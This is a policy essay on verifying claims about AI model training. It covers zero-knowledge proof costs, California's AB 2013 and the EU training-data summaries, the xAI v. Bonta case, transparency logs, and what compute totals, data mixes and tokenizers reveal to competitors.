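Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Verifying international agreements on AI* that zero-knowledge proofs would add about 5 × 10^5 times the computation used for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this for existing methods but dispute that it is unavoidable, and estimate an overhead of 2 to 10%. The difference comes mainly from sampling. By their count, checking every number in a step would take about 100,000 times as much proving as checking the samples. Their lower figure is therefore the overhead of being ready for spot checks, and a complete proof would still be far from practical.

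| Item, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of additions | 1.6 to 8.2% of training | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters and 8 chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5% of training | Estimated |
| Proving one complete step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, or $14,000 | Estimated |
| A mixed set of checks over the whole run | $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Estimated |
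| Working proof of concept | About 36 months, so mid-2029 | Estimated |

The measured figure may not hold at full scale. It rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192, and developers often train on longer texts. Large clusters also split single multiplications across several chips. The settings that make the results repeatable reduce communication speed between those chips by at least 64%, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom software could avoid most of the loss.

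The developer must also be able to reproduce any step the auditor chooses. In the running example, one copy of the parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of the million steps would take about 200 petabytes. To use less storage, the developer can keep recent copies and recreate older ones from checkpoints. A developer that can't reproduce a chosen step fails the check.

Chips occasionally flip a bit without anyone noticing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a rate of one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean 54 to 540 errors in the running example's 5.4 million chip-hours. Because each error looks the same as tampering, the auditor would have to decide how many to excuse, and a dishonest developer could try to hide its changes among them.

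The 36-month estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is how to prove backpropagation, the part of a training step that calculates how to adjust the parameters. As of June 2026, nobody had proved it in zero knowledge, in the chips' own arithmetic, for a language model of even a million parameters. If such proofs turn out to be impractical, the protocol will need a new design. Ansari also ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 technical mechanisms for governing AI computation.

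The design covers only the initial training of dense models in one data centre. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few parts of the network, so the developer would also have to commit to the choice of parts and prove it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its own training data, so the proof would have to cover that generation and the scoring of the results. With several data centres, different companies may control the cables that the witness must monitor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat all three cases as extensions, but say the first two are increasingly important to frontier models. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so a proof of initial training alone could not settle a claim under that law.

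### Trusting the code and the wording

If the system worked, the developer would hardly need to trust the regulator to keep its records secret. A leak of the regulator's file would expose hashes, proofs, the length of the run, the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The design also adds up the FLOP in a public counter, which would reveal the compute total that the developer in the running example wants to hide. A committed counter with a range proof would avoid this.

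Both sides would depend heavily on the checker program instead. It is public and the same for every model, so rival developers and governments could all inspect it. But it has to reproduce each chip type's rounding exactly, and a mistake could make it reject an honest developer's calculation or accept a false one. An error in the zkVM could undermine every proof made with it.

They would also have to agree on exactly what to prove. A proof that one run stayed below 10^25 FLOP does not cover the computation used to generate synthetic training data with another model, which the European Commission counts. A proof that a public classifier flagged less than 1% of the training data is of little use if the classifier is inaccurate. Regulators would need staff who could spot such gaps before training began, because the developer commits to the claims at the start.

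*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks when the parties want to rely only on cryptography, and sampling or trusted hardware for other settings. A national regulator that can already demand records and punish false answers may find an auditor or a clean room good enough, and both are available sooner. The case for this research is stronger for agreements between rival governments, because neither would let the other's inspectors read its developers' training logs.

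## Public summaries and public logs compared with private filings

Most of the arrangements so far leave the evidence with the developer, a regulator and perhaps an auditor. An author whose book is in the training data cannot contest a filing they never see, and neither can a data vendor who knows the developer never bought a licence. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the regulator reads what it receives or treats every company alike, a problem the unpublished White House framework already raises. These are the main reasons for making some of the evidence public.

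A developer can publish a summary of its training data. It can also publish a commitment to its training log, so that others can later check the log against that commitment.

### What California and the EU require

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. It covers systems released since 1 January 2022, except those used solely for security, aircraft or national defence. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the summary's 12 topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data.

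The EU's AI Act requires a public summary for every general-purpose model, including open models that are exempt from the technical documentation requirement. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025.

| | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Format | None prescribed | Standard form |
| Amount of data | A number, or a range or estimate if the data keeps changing | Broad bands, the highest for text being over 10 trillion tokens |
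| Sources | Sources or owners of datasets | Names of large public datasets, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content |
| Penalty | Probably up to $2,500 per violation, under general consumer law | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The list of domains is the most concrete item, because a publisher can check it for its own website. Neither law requires developers to disclose the compute total or exact shares of the data mix. The developer in the running example, which used 13 trillion tokens, would tick the same box as a rival that used 40 trillion.

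### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together, so readers can't tell from it which sources went into which model. It lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the size as "trillions of tokens" and the start of collection as around 2018.

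Anthropic's summary is also general, though *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes OpenAI's as "particularly so". xAI, which develops the Grok models, listed similarly broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. None of these summaries would help an illustrator find out whether a developer had used a particular drawing.

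In Europe, OpenAI files a separate form for each model family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its figures also apply to all later releases in that model's lifecycle. One form can therefore cover several versions, and it doesn't show what changed between them.

### The case of xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, and posted its summary the next day as a precaution. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued.

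xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. A competitor that learned the sources could acquire the ones it lacked. xAI says that forced publication takes its property without compensation. It also says the law upset the expectations on which it had invested since early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill. Since *Monsanto* made the outcome depend on what a company could expect at the time, this argument is stronger for xAI's older models than for those it built after the law passed.

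The company's other main argument is that the First Amendment protects it from having to speak. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to have a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to that interest. According to Lawfare, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied that test in 2024 when it blocked a state law on social media companies' content moderation reports. xAI also argues that AB 2013 is too vague because a developer cannot tell whether its summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

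Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that xAI could bring the case because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But xAI had described the industry in general terms, without alleging that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He agreed that datasets could be trade secrets, but a company has to identify a secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field.

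That requirement means a developer has to describe the secret it wants to protect. But courts can let a company file such details under seal, so xAI could still give the specifics that its motion lacked.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge reasoned that courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that require disclosure directly to the public, unless the disclosure is commercial speech. AB 2013's disclosures probably are commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, so the judge applied a less demanding test. The evidence did not yet show whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as saying xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires that success be likely. On vagueness, the judge noted that xAI itself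 used "dataset" without apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed. In its reply brief, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what data to collect. California calls the summaries ordinary product information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the state, compares them to an ingredient label and asks for an even more lenient test, reserved for factual and uncontroversial disclosures. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

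The Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The district court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still post their summaries. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, so the constitutional questions may remain unresolved for some time.

If xAI wins its lawsuit on the ground that the law compels it to address the public, states could probably still require developers to file the same information confidentially. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling could also affect the transparency rules in SB 53.

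### Three gaps in public summaries

Shen and colleagues support transparency but argue that the current summaries neither achieve their stated goals nor allow anyone to check them. They describe three fallacies that each leave a gap.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose. People who want to know whether a model was trained on their personal data or their novel need to be able to search the training data, and no current law lets them. Someone checking whether the data represents society fairly needs a large random sample. Even fair data would not guarantee a fair model, because developers can weight some examples more heavily during training.

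A disclosure law can require developers to publish statements without ensuring that the statements are true. Shen and colleagues cite nutrition labels, a common model for AI transparency, as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agencies responsible later stopped random checks. California's AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, although the state's Justice Department has since requested money to monitor and enforce it. A developer that admits using copyrighted books also gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit, which could cost it far more than a $2,500 penalty for saying too little.

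The impact gap arises when accurate information doesn't change what companies do. Few consumers will read a long list of datasets, and those who object to a practice may find that every developer follows it. Companies can also disclose too much. After American law required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting carried less risk than leaving it out. A developer could likewise declare that all its data may contain copyrighted material.

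These criticisms count against parts of both xAI's case and California's. Most consumers may get little from the summaries, as xAI says, but journalists, academics and campaign groups could compare them on consumers' behalf, as Shen and colleagues recommend. To be comparable, the summaries would need a common format and more detail than OpenAI's California summary provides.

If a developer publishes a commitment to its training log along with its summary, the summary could be checked later even if nobody can check it today. A court or regulator could order the developer to open the log, then confirm that the log matches the commitment and compare it with the summary.

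### Fixing a root in a public log

A transparency log is a public, append-only list that anyone can check for altered or deleted entries. Rekor, one of the best known, is run by the open-source project Sigstore and records signatures on software. The developer in the running example could record the root of its Merkle tree in such a log.

1. At the end of each day, the developer calculates the root of all the records so far, signs it and sends it to the log.
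2. The log adds the signed root to its own Merkle tree. It returns an inclusion proof and a signed checkpoint, which states the length of the list and the root of the log's whole tree.
3. When the log has grown, anyone with an old checkpoint can ask for a consistency proof. This is a short series of hashes showing that the old list is the unchanged beginning of the new one.
4. Monitors download the entries and look for anything unexpected, such as two different roots for the same run on the same day.

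The entry also needs a reliable date. The original version of Rekor signs the time from its own clock. The newer version, released in 2025, relies on a separate timestamp authority, which signs a statement of when it received a given hash. Either way, the date shows only that the root existed by then. The developer can show that it did not prepare the records months earlier by including in each day's records a random number that a public service published that morning.

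The log's operator could still cheat by showing the regulator one list and journalists another. To prevent this, some logs use witnesses, independent organisations that sign a checkpoint only if it is consistent with the last one they signed. Suppose everyone accepts only checkpoints signed by three of five witnesses. Two conflicting lists would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both.

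The developer could still give the Commission a short training log and California a longer one, but this would leave two roots in the public log, where everyone could see them.

### The same root in a private filing

The developer could instead send its daily root to the European Commission and get a signed receipt. This commits the developer to its records just as firmly, as long as the Commission's clock is right and its files are accurate and complete.

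With a private filing, outsiders would have to trust the regulator's record of the filing date. If an official accepted a corrected root after the deadline and gave it the earlier date, nobody else could tell. A developer could also file different roots in Brussels and Sacramento, and the two regulators would notice only if they compared them. A public log also protects the developer, who can use it to prove when it committed to its records even if the regulator loses the file.

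### What anchoring gives away

Anchoring means placing a commitment where people can later establish its content and date. If the records are well salted, the root reveals nothing about the training data, but the log entry shows who is training a model, when, and how often.

In the running example, a new root would appear on each of 28 days. A competitor might have read in the press that the developer's cluster has 8,192 chips. If it assumed 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, it would calculate 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP per day and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP over the 28 days, which is within 2% of the total the developer wanted to hide. A gap of several days would suggest that the run had failed, and the final root would reveal that a new model was nearly ready.

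Sigstore's usual method of signing can reveal more, because it publishes the email address or automated process behind each signature. The developer can avoid this by signing with a company key. Using a new, anonymous key for every entry would also hide the company, but monitors could then no longer link its entries. The developer could anchor ten versions of its records and later open whichever one suited it, and outsiders could not tell that the other versions were also its own.

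### The dispute over domain names

Website security had the same conflict. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to confirm that a site is genuine. In 2011 intruders broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where domain owners can find certificates they never requested. Since 2018 its Chrome browser has required all newly issued public certificates to be logged.

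The logs also publish the name of every site that gets its own certificate, such as newproduct.example.com, sometimes before the owner has announced the site. Some companies wanted to hide these names. An early proposal would have let them log "?.example.com" instead, and Symantec, then a large certificate authority, ran a log that hid such details.

Critics objected that the owner of example.com would see that a certificate existed but not whether it belonged to the owner or an attacker. Chrome never accepted redacted entries, and the revised 2021 specification omits redaction. It suggests alternatives, including a wildcard certificate for "*.example.com", which covers every site directly under that domain without naming any.

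Like a wildcard, a daily root could hide when and how often an AI developer trains. At almost no cost, the developer could publish one root every day, covering all its training runs and including a fresh random number so that the root changes even when nothing happens. Competitors would see 365 entries a year whether it trained one model or twenty. Each run would have one fixed place in the daily tree, so the developer could not give the same run two logs.

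### Ways to publish less, or later

Batching would hide the developer's name too. An intermediary collects roots from 16 developers, combines them in a tree and publishes only the top hash. Each developer keeps the four hashes that connect its root to the published one. Outsiders can no longer count any developer's roots, so they have to trust the intermediary to accept only one from each.

A developer could also get a timestamp without publishing anything, by sending a hash of the record to a timestamp authority and keeping the signed reply. Under EU law, courts presume that the date on a timestamp from a "qualified" provider is accurate. But a developer can timestamp many versions of a record and show only one, so a timestamp doesn't show that the record is the only version.

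Delaying publication keeps the training schedule secret when secrecy matters most. A developer might publish its root in a public log six months after training, but the log would then prove only that the root existed by that later date. Outsiders would need a timestamp or a regulator's receipt to verify the earlier date.

Release is a natural deadline for publishing a privately filed root, because everyone then knows that the model exists. But a developer might use a model only internally for years, and the root might never be published. A rule could require publication within a fixed period after training ends, for example a year, whether or not the developer has released the model. Until publication, the regulator could still alter its files unnoticed.

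The regulator could prevent this by doing the batching itself. Every evening it would put the root for each registered training run into a tree with 1,024 places, fill the empty places with random values and publish only the top hash in a log with independent witnesses. Outsiders would see one hash a day and learn nothing about who was training. The regulator could not later replace a root or backdate a late one without contradicting the published hash. When a model came out, its developer would publish the root with a proof of ten hashes, and anyone could check the date. The developer might still register the same run under two names, and only the regulator could notice before release.

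## What compute totals, token counts and data mixes reveal to competitors

Range proofs, clean rooms and batched logs take time and money, much of it spent hiding the compute total, the token count and the data mix. Whether hiding each one is worth the expense depends on what a competitor could do with it and how much of it the competitor can already work out.

### Size and budget from a compute total

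A compute total alone does not reveal a model's size. Under the rule C = 6ND, the running example's 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP fixes only the product of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), so many combinations of the two fit.

| Parameters, N | Tokens, D | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 26 trillion | 520 |
| 100 billion | 13 trillion | 130 |
| 200 billion | 6.5 trillion | 32.5 |
| 255 billion | 5.1 trillion | 20 |

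A competitor could guess by assuming a typical ratio of tokens to parameters. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of training computation. The last row uses that ratio. Many developers now use far more tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In the running example, the guess would be too high by a factor of about 2.5.

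If the competitor also knows that the model was trained on 13 trillion tokens, it can use the rule to calculate that the model has 100 billion parameters. If a dense model's parameters are published, anyone can count them and use the rule to calculate the token count from a published compute total.

The calculation reveals less about a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a public database of AI models, counts only these active parameters. According to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the larger of the company's two coding models has 225.8 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. A competitor that knew the model's compute total and token count could calculate only the active parameter count. It could not reliably infer the total parameter count from that, because the ratio between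 the two varies. The ratio is about 10 for this model but 18 for V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Reinforcement learning also makes the estimate too high, because it adds computation that the initial token count does not cover. Suppose another developer reports the same compute total and 13 trillion tokens, but spent 2 × 10^24 FLOP of that total on reinforcement learning. The equation would still give 100 billion parameters, although the model has only about 74 billion.

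Competitors can also use the total to estimate what the run cost. At $2 per chip-hour, the example's 5.4 million chip-hours would cost about $11 million. The developer's whole budget is harder to infer, because the share spent on the final run varies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes IBM as spending $2 million of a $10 million budget on the final pre-training run. The company Writer put about four-fifths of its smaller budget into the final run. In the running example, IBM's share would give a budget of $55 million, and Writer's would give $14 million. The compute total also doesn't show how much hardware the developer has, since 8,192 chips running for four weeks do the same work as 2,048 running for sixteen.

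A strong competitor might learn most by comparing the compute total with the model's test results. If a model matched the leading models with a fifth of their compute, competitors would know that a more efficient method existed, though not what it was, and could put more researchers on finding it.

### Token counts and the supply of data

A token count can overstate how much usable text a developer has, because it counts a token again each time the model trains on it. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a small Turkish model whose developers made two passes over a collection of 108 billion tokens, so the model processed about 216 billion. The 13 trillion tokens in the running example could likewise be 6.5 trillion used twice.

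Some of the tokens may also be synthetic. Poolside repeated its smaller high-quality datasets many times when training its first model. For its second, it repeated them much less by using rephrased versions of the text. Two developers with the same token count could therefore have very different amounts of original text.

A competitor that had run out of good data at 8 trillion tokens would learn from another company's total of 13 trillion that there was a way to use more. That might persuade it to buy or generate data. It would need the split between original, repeated and synthetic text to learn how the other company reached its total.

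Companies disclose the amount of training data they use more readily than its other properties. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 companies they assessed disclosed the amount. The five included Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which compete with the leading closed developers, so at least some large companies think they can reveal it and still compete.

### What a data mix is worth

A data mix can be as short as the five lines in *MoganBert-TR*: 52.6% general web text, 20.8% high-quality Turkish, 13.8% educational English, 10.0% code and 2.8% English mathematics.

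It takes much more work to find a good mix than to write it down. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, express the search as

k* = the mix k that minimises L(θ(k))

Here k is the list of shares, θ(k) is the set of parameters that results from training on that mix, and L is the model's error on text held back for testing. Finding θ(k) for each candidate mix requires a separate training run. Developers usually try the candidates on much smaller models, called proxies, and use the best-performing mix for the large one.

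*Olmix* (2026) reports that choosing the data mix carefully improved results on practical tasks by 11.6% compared with no mixing. Changing the mix during training can help further. In *RegMix-D*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that a billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens did better across 13 tasks with a changing mix than with a fixed mix chosen by either of two established methods.

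A developer that discloses only each data type's share of the total tokens doesn't reveal whether or how the mix changed during training. If code makes up 20% of the tokens, the developer may have used 20% throughout, or 10% for the first three-quarters of the run and 50% for the rest.

The 11.6% probably overstates what a competitor would gain from a leaked mix. A serious competitor already tunes its own mix, so it would gain only the leaked mix's advantage over its own, and these experiments do not measure that.

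A leaked data mix would also save a competitor the cost of searching for one, but researchers disagree about how large that cost is. *FastMix* (2026) describes a method that finds a mix in 1.3 GPU-hours with a single proxy model, where an earlier method needed 512. If this worked for frontier models, a competitor could find a good mix itself for a few dollars. But according to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small proxies become inaccurate when the developer also wants good results in mathematics and code. Mid-sized proxies are more accurate but cost too much for many research institutes. The largest developers can afford them, so a leaked mix might help a smaller company more than a leading rival.

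A mix may also work poorly for another company's model. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) compared the best mixes for models of 70 million and 280 million parameters and found a cosine similarity of 91%. This measure compares the directions of the mixes as vectors, and it can make them look more alike than they are. For example, a mix of 50% web text, 30% code and 20% books has a 91% similarity to a mix of 35%, 25% and 40%, which contains twice as many books. Chen and colleagues list poor transfer between datasets, models and goals among the field's main problems.

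Even if a competitor knows that licensed books made up 15% of the tokens, it still doesn't have the data, the licences or the developer's methods for cleaning the text.

### Reading the mix from a tokenizer

Competitors can already estimate some data mixes from tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Many developers publish their tokenizers so that customers can calculate what a query will cost. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that a tokenizer contains evidence about the text its developer used to build it.

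Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The published list of merges therefore records which pair was most common at each stage. Suppose samples of English and code contain four pairs at these rates:

| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 |
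| B | 10 | 40 |
| C | 12 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 5 |

Let a be the share of code. If the tokenizer merged A before B, then A was at least as common in the whole collection:

30(1 − a) + 5a ≥ 10(1 − a) + 40a

So a is at most 36%. If it merged C before D, then by the same reasoning a is at least 35%. Hayase and colleagues collect such comparisons from thousands of merges, updating the counts after each one, and calculate the mix that best fits them.

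They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixes. The table converts their results for mixes of five categories into typical errors.

| Categories | Typical error in each share | Error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural languages | 0.02 percentage points | 20 points |
| Programming languages | 0.06 points | 20 points |
| Web, books, code, Wikipedia and academic text | 1.3 points | 20 points |

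A competitor would be less accurate in practice, because it lacks samples of the developer's data. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points.

The method estimated that code made up 63% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that non-English text made up 39% of the data for GPT-4o's. But developers do not always train the tokenizer and the model on the same mix. Meta reported that the training data for its first Llama model was 4.5% books and 82% web pages. The method estimated 23% and 11%, and Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta used different data for the tokenizer. For Llama 3, Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so a competitor analysing those merges would learn about OpenAI's data instead of Meta's.

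*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) goes into finer detail than earlier work by estimating how often individual tokens occurred in a hidden corpus. The estimates were off by about 3% of the true value at best, and by more than 30% in some settings. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so at least one large developer has staff studying how to make such estimates.

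*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a particular dataset was used to train a tokenizer. Given one dataset that was used and one that was not, the best method ranked the used one higher about 77% of the time for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. A competitor or publisher could use such a result to decide which datasets to investigate, but it would be weak evidence in court. Removing rare tokens from the vocabulary makes the test less accurate, but it also makes the tokenizer less efficient. A developer can also keep its tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

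### Outside estimates and what companies publish

Outsiders also estimate compute totals. Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from a model's size and the amount of training data. If those figures are secret, it uses the hardware method that the European Commission also accepts, usually assuming that large training runs achieve 30% to 50% of the chips' peak speed. If it also knows little about the hardware, it can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute totals are public.

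It gives each estimate a confidence label with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If its central estimate for the running example were exactly right, the ranges would be as follows.

| Label | Margin | Range for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 2.6 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Likely | 10 times | 7.8 × 10^23 to 7.8 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 2.5 × 10^23 to 2.4 × 10^26 |

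All three ranges include the European threshold of 10^25, so a regulator could not use such an estimate to settle the developer's claim. The ranges also show that competitors would learn something new from an exact total, even though they already know roughly how large the run was.

Some developers publish enough to make these estimates unnecessary. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gave 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It also gave the chip-hours, so readers could check the result. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek disclosed the amount of data for its later R1 model, but not its breakdown by language or subject. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases with downloadable parameters and found that none included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

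The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 kinds of information about how they build, release and monitor their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. Part of the fall may be due to stricter scoring, since 55 of the 100 items were new. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed a compute total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave none in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

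In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies averaged 26% on computation and 15% on the properties of their data, the lowest score for any major topic. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the total compute used in their final training run. Companies that publish a model's parameters may still disclose little else about it. DeepSeek, for example, scored 32 and Alibaba 26.

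### Competition or copyright

Developers say they keep training data secret because of competition. In its lawsuit, xAI calls training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Research on data mixes gives this some support, since a good mix improves a model and the more reliable ways of finding one are expensive.

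Critics answer that secrecy mainly protects developers from copyright claims. Wan and colleagues agree that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. That is far more than anyone has shown a data mix to be worth. They suggest that companies may regard their investment in computation, where copyright is not at stake, as a competitive advantage.

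IBM earned every point for disclosure about data and computation, which suggests that other companies could disclose more. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value legal reassurance, and its example cannot show how much the same openness would harm a frontier developer.

Concern about copyright claims and concern about competition give a developer reasons to hide different things. An author with a possible claim needs the names of the sources, while a competitor with its own large collection would gain more from the exact shares, the schedule and the cleaning methods. A developer worried only about competition could list the public datasets it used, in alphabetical order and without shares, and reveal little, because its rivals can download the same datasets. If it refused to do even that, copyright would be the likelier explanation. Naming private suppliers would reveal more,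 because a competitor could approach them.

Filing the data mix confidentially with a regulator helps protect it from competitors, but less so from authors, who may persuade a court to order the developer to hand over the same records.

### Rounding, bands, delay and a yes or no

A developer can also publish a less exact figure. Suppose a competitor already knows that the dense model in the running example used 13 trillion tokens. The table shows what the competitor could learn about the model's size from different versions of the compute total.

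| Published figure | Possible number of parameters |
|---|---|
| 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | about 100 billion |
| 8 × 10^24, rounded to one digit | 96 to 109 billion |
| Between 10^24 and 10^25 | 13 to 128 billion |
| Below 10^25 | under 128 billion |

Rounding a compute total hides very little from competitors and can make the figure useless to a regulator. A total of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP rounds to 10^25, so a reader could not tell whether it was above or below a legal threshold of 10^25. Reporting a range instead avoids this problem if the ranges begin and end at the legal thresholds.

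A band can still reveal the exact figure if the developer updates it during training. The example run adds about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If the developer announced the day the total passed 5 × 10^24 FLOP, competitors would know that day's total to within one day's computation. They could then work out the final figure from the length of the run. Publishing a single band after training ends is safer.

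Disclosing whether a model's training compute exceeds a threshold usually reveals less than disclosing a narrow band. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2028, so a "yes" would place a model in a large group. The answer is more informative to someone who already has an estimate. If a competitor thought the example model had used between 7.8 × 10^23 and 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, learning that it was below 10^25 would narrow that range from a factor of 100 to a factor of about 13. Many model sizes would still be possible, so a developer concerned only about revealing N and D could publish the answer and use cryptography only to prove it.

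Delay lets a developer publish the exact figure once it matters less. Mozilla estimates that the best open models trail closed ones by about four months, so a year-old compute total would usually describe a model that others had already matched. A data mix may stay valuable for longer. *Olmix* simulated five rounds in which a developer added, removed or revised datasets. Keeping the old proportions for unchanged data and recalculating only the rest worked as well as recalculating the whole mix, and took 74% less computation. A competitor with a similar collection might reuse parts of an old mix in the same way, so a delay long enough for the compute total could be too short for the mix.

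## Who chooses the records that are shown

A developer can mislead a verifier without falsifying anything, by choosing which genuine records to open. Suppose the developer in the running example claims that at most a fifth of its training data is code, when the true share is 40%. If each record draws on a single kind of source, the log has about 629,000 records without code to choose from. The developer opens 300 records, only 30 of them code, and every inclusion proof passes. The verifier sees 10% code and accepts the claim.

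Economists have studied this kind of cherry-picking for decades, along with a simpler problem in which someone either shows their evidence or says nothing.

### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that people who can prove good news will do so, and that everyone should therefore read silence as bad news. For example, five developers might have licences for 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of their training data. Each can prove its figure at no cost and wants the regulator to think the figure is high. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 30%, so the developers at 50% and 40% do better by disclosing. The other three average 20%, so the one at 30% discloses too. That leaves an average of 15%, so the developer at 20% also discloses, and the regulator then knows that the silent developer is at 10%.

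This process, called unravelling, would make compulsory disclosure unnecessary, but it works only if the regulator knows that every developer has a figure to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers keep quiet even when disclosure would not reduce the firm's future earnings. In one, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

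The effect can be large. Suppose licensed shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a fraction q of developers kept no records. Developers that do have records then stay silent if their share is below

√q ÷ (1 + √q)

If one developer in nine has no records, the cut-off is 25%, and developers with figures below it can stay silent. A third of the silent developers have no records and two-thirds are hiding a low figure, but the regulator can't tell them apart. If only one in a hundred has no records, developers below 9% can still hide their figures.

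Outside information does not necessarily prevent selective disclosure. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a firm whose investors have private information, and the manager still discloses only sufficiently good news. A regulator with its own rough estimate of a developer's compute might likewise see only favorable records.

A developer that has a duty to keep a training log has a poor excuse if it claims to have no records, and one that filed a commitment during training would find it hard to make that claim at all. The EU's documentation rules require totals but not a record of each step, so a developer there could still say that it never kept a full log.

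### What people do in experiments

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they were right about how receivers would react. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A regulator that examines a handful of developers a year, and may never learn which ones misled it, gets very little feedback.

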